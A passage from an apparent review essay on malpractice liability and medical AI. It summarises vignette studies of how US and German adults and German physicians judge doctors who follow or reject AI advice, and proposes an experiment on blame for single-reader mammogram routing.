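A rough calculation shows how a recorded software flag could lead a radiologist to order more tests. Suppose she weighs only the risk of losing a lawsuit against the trouble of a further test, and without software would order the test whenever the chance of disease was above 2%. If a recorded flag raises her chance of losing from 56% to 75%, that threshold drops to 1.5%. Baird notes that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. Fear of lawsuits is already common. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the Society of Breast Imaging in which over 52% of respondents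 named it as a source of stress.

Both studies used short written cases, without the witnesses and deliberation of a trial. The same research group ran both and used the same brain bleed case, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Doctors and patients as judges

In some countries, professional experts influence malpractice cases more than juries do. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues tested in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) whether these experts judge differently. They repeated an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had run on 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), and added people in Germany, where courts rely heavily on experts they appoint.

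The case concerns chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, not imaging. An AI system recommends either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

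| Raters | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The value of 6.07 corrects an evident misprint in the paper. US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with her, whichever dose she gave. Among German physicians, agreement added 0.76 points for the nonstandard dose and 0.24 for the standard one, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. The physicians rated a nonstandard dose as highly as a standard one if the AI had recommended it, so they did not ignore the software in favour of their own professional standards.

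Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI. The same ratings are less reassuring for a doctor who serves as the last check, because they mean that agreeing with the software is usually the safer choice for her. The differences are modest, though. The average rating was above the middle of the scale in every group, even when the doctor rejected the AI's advice and departed from standard care.

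Patients face a related problem when they see both opinions. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, US adults imagined having a lung scan because of personal risk factors. They received an AI system's reading and a radiologist's, first in an electronic health record and then in a conversation. The researchers expect people at high risk of lung cancer to find it especially hard to accept a radiologist's reading that is less worrying than the AI system's. Their participants were a broad sample of adults, few of whom would normally have such a scan. The researchers also note that health services have no agreed way to tell patients about AI results, so reactions may depend on how a hospital presents them.

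In all of these experiments, a doctor judged the case that went wrong, and participants decided how reasonable or acceptable that judgement was. None of the experiments measured trust in a staged pipeline, where the harm may come from an output that no person examined, or from a mammogram that only one radiologist read because software had marked a second reading as unnecessary. People might blame the radiologist, the hospital that adopted the routing rule or the company that supplied the software.

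An experiment could test this by describing a woman whose mammogram got a low risk score but turned out to have shown a tumour. Some participants would learn that two radiologists had read it, and others that software had assigned it to only one. Half of each group would also see the programme's audit results. With nearly 400 people in each of the four resulting groups, the study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between any two. If the audit results changed people's judgements less than the presence of a second reader did, trust in the programme would depend more on its review rule than on its record of errors.
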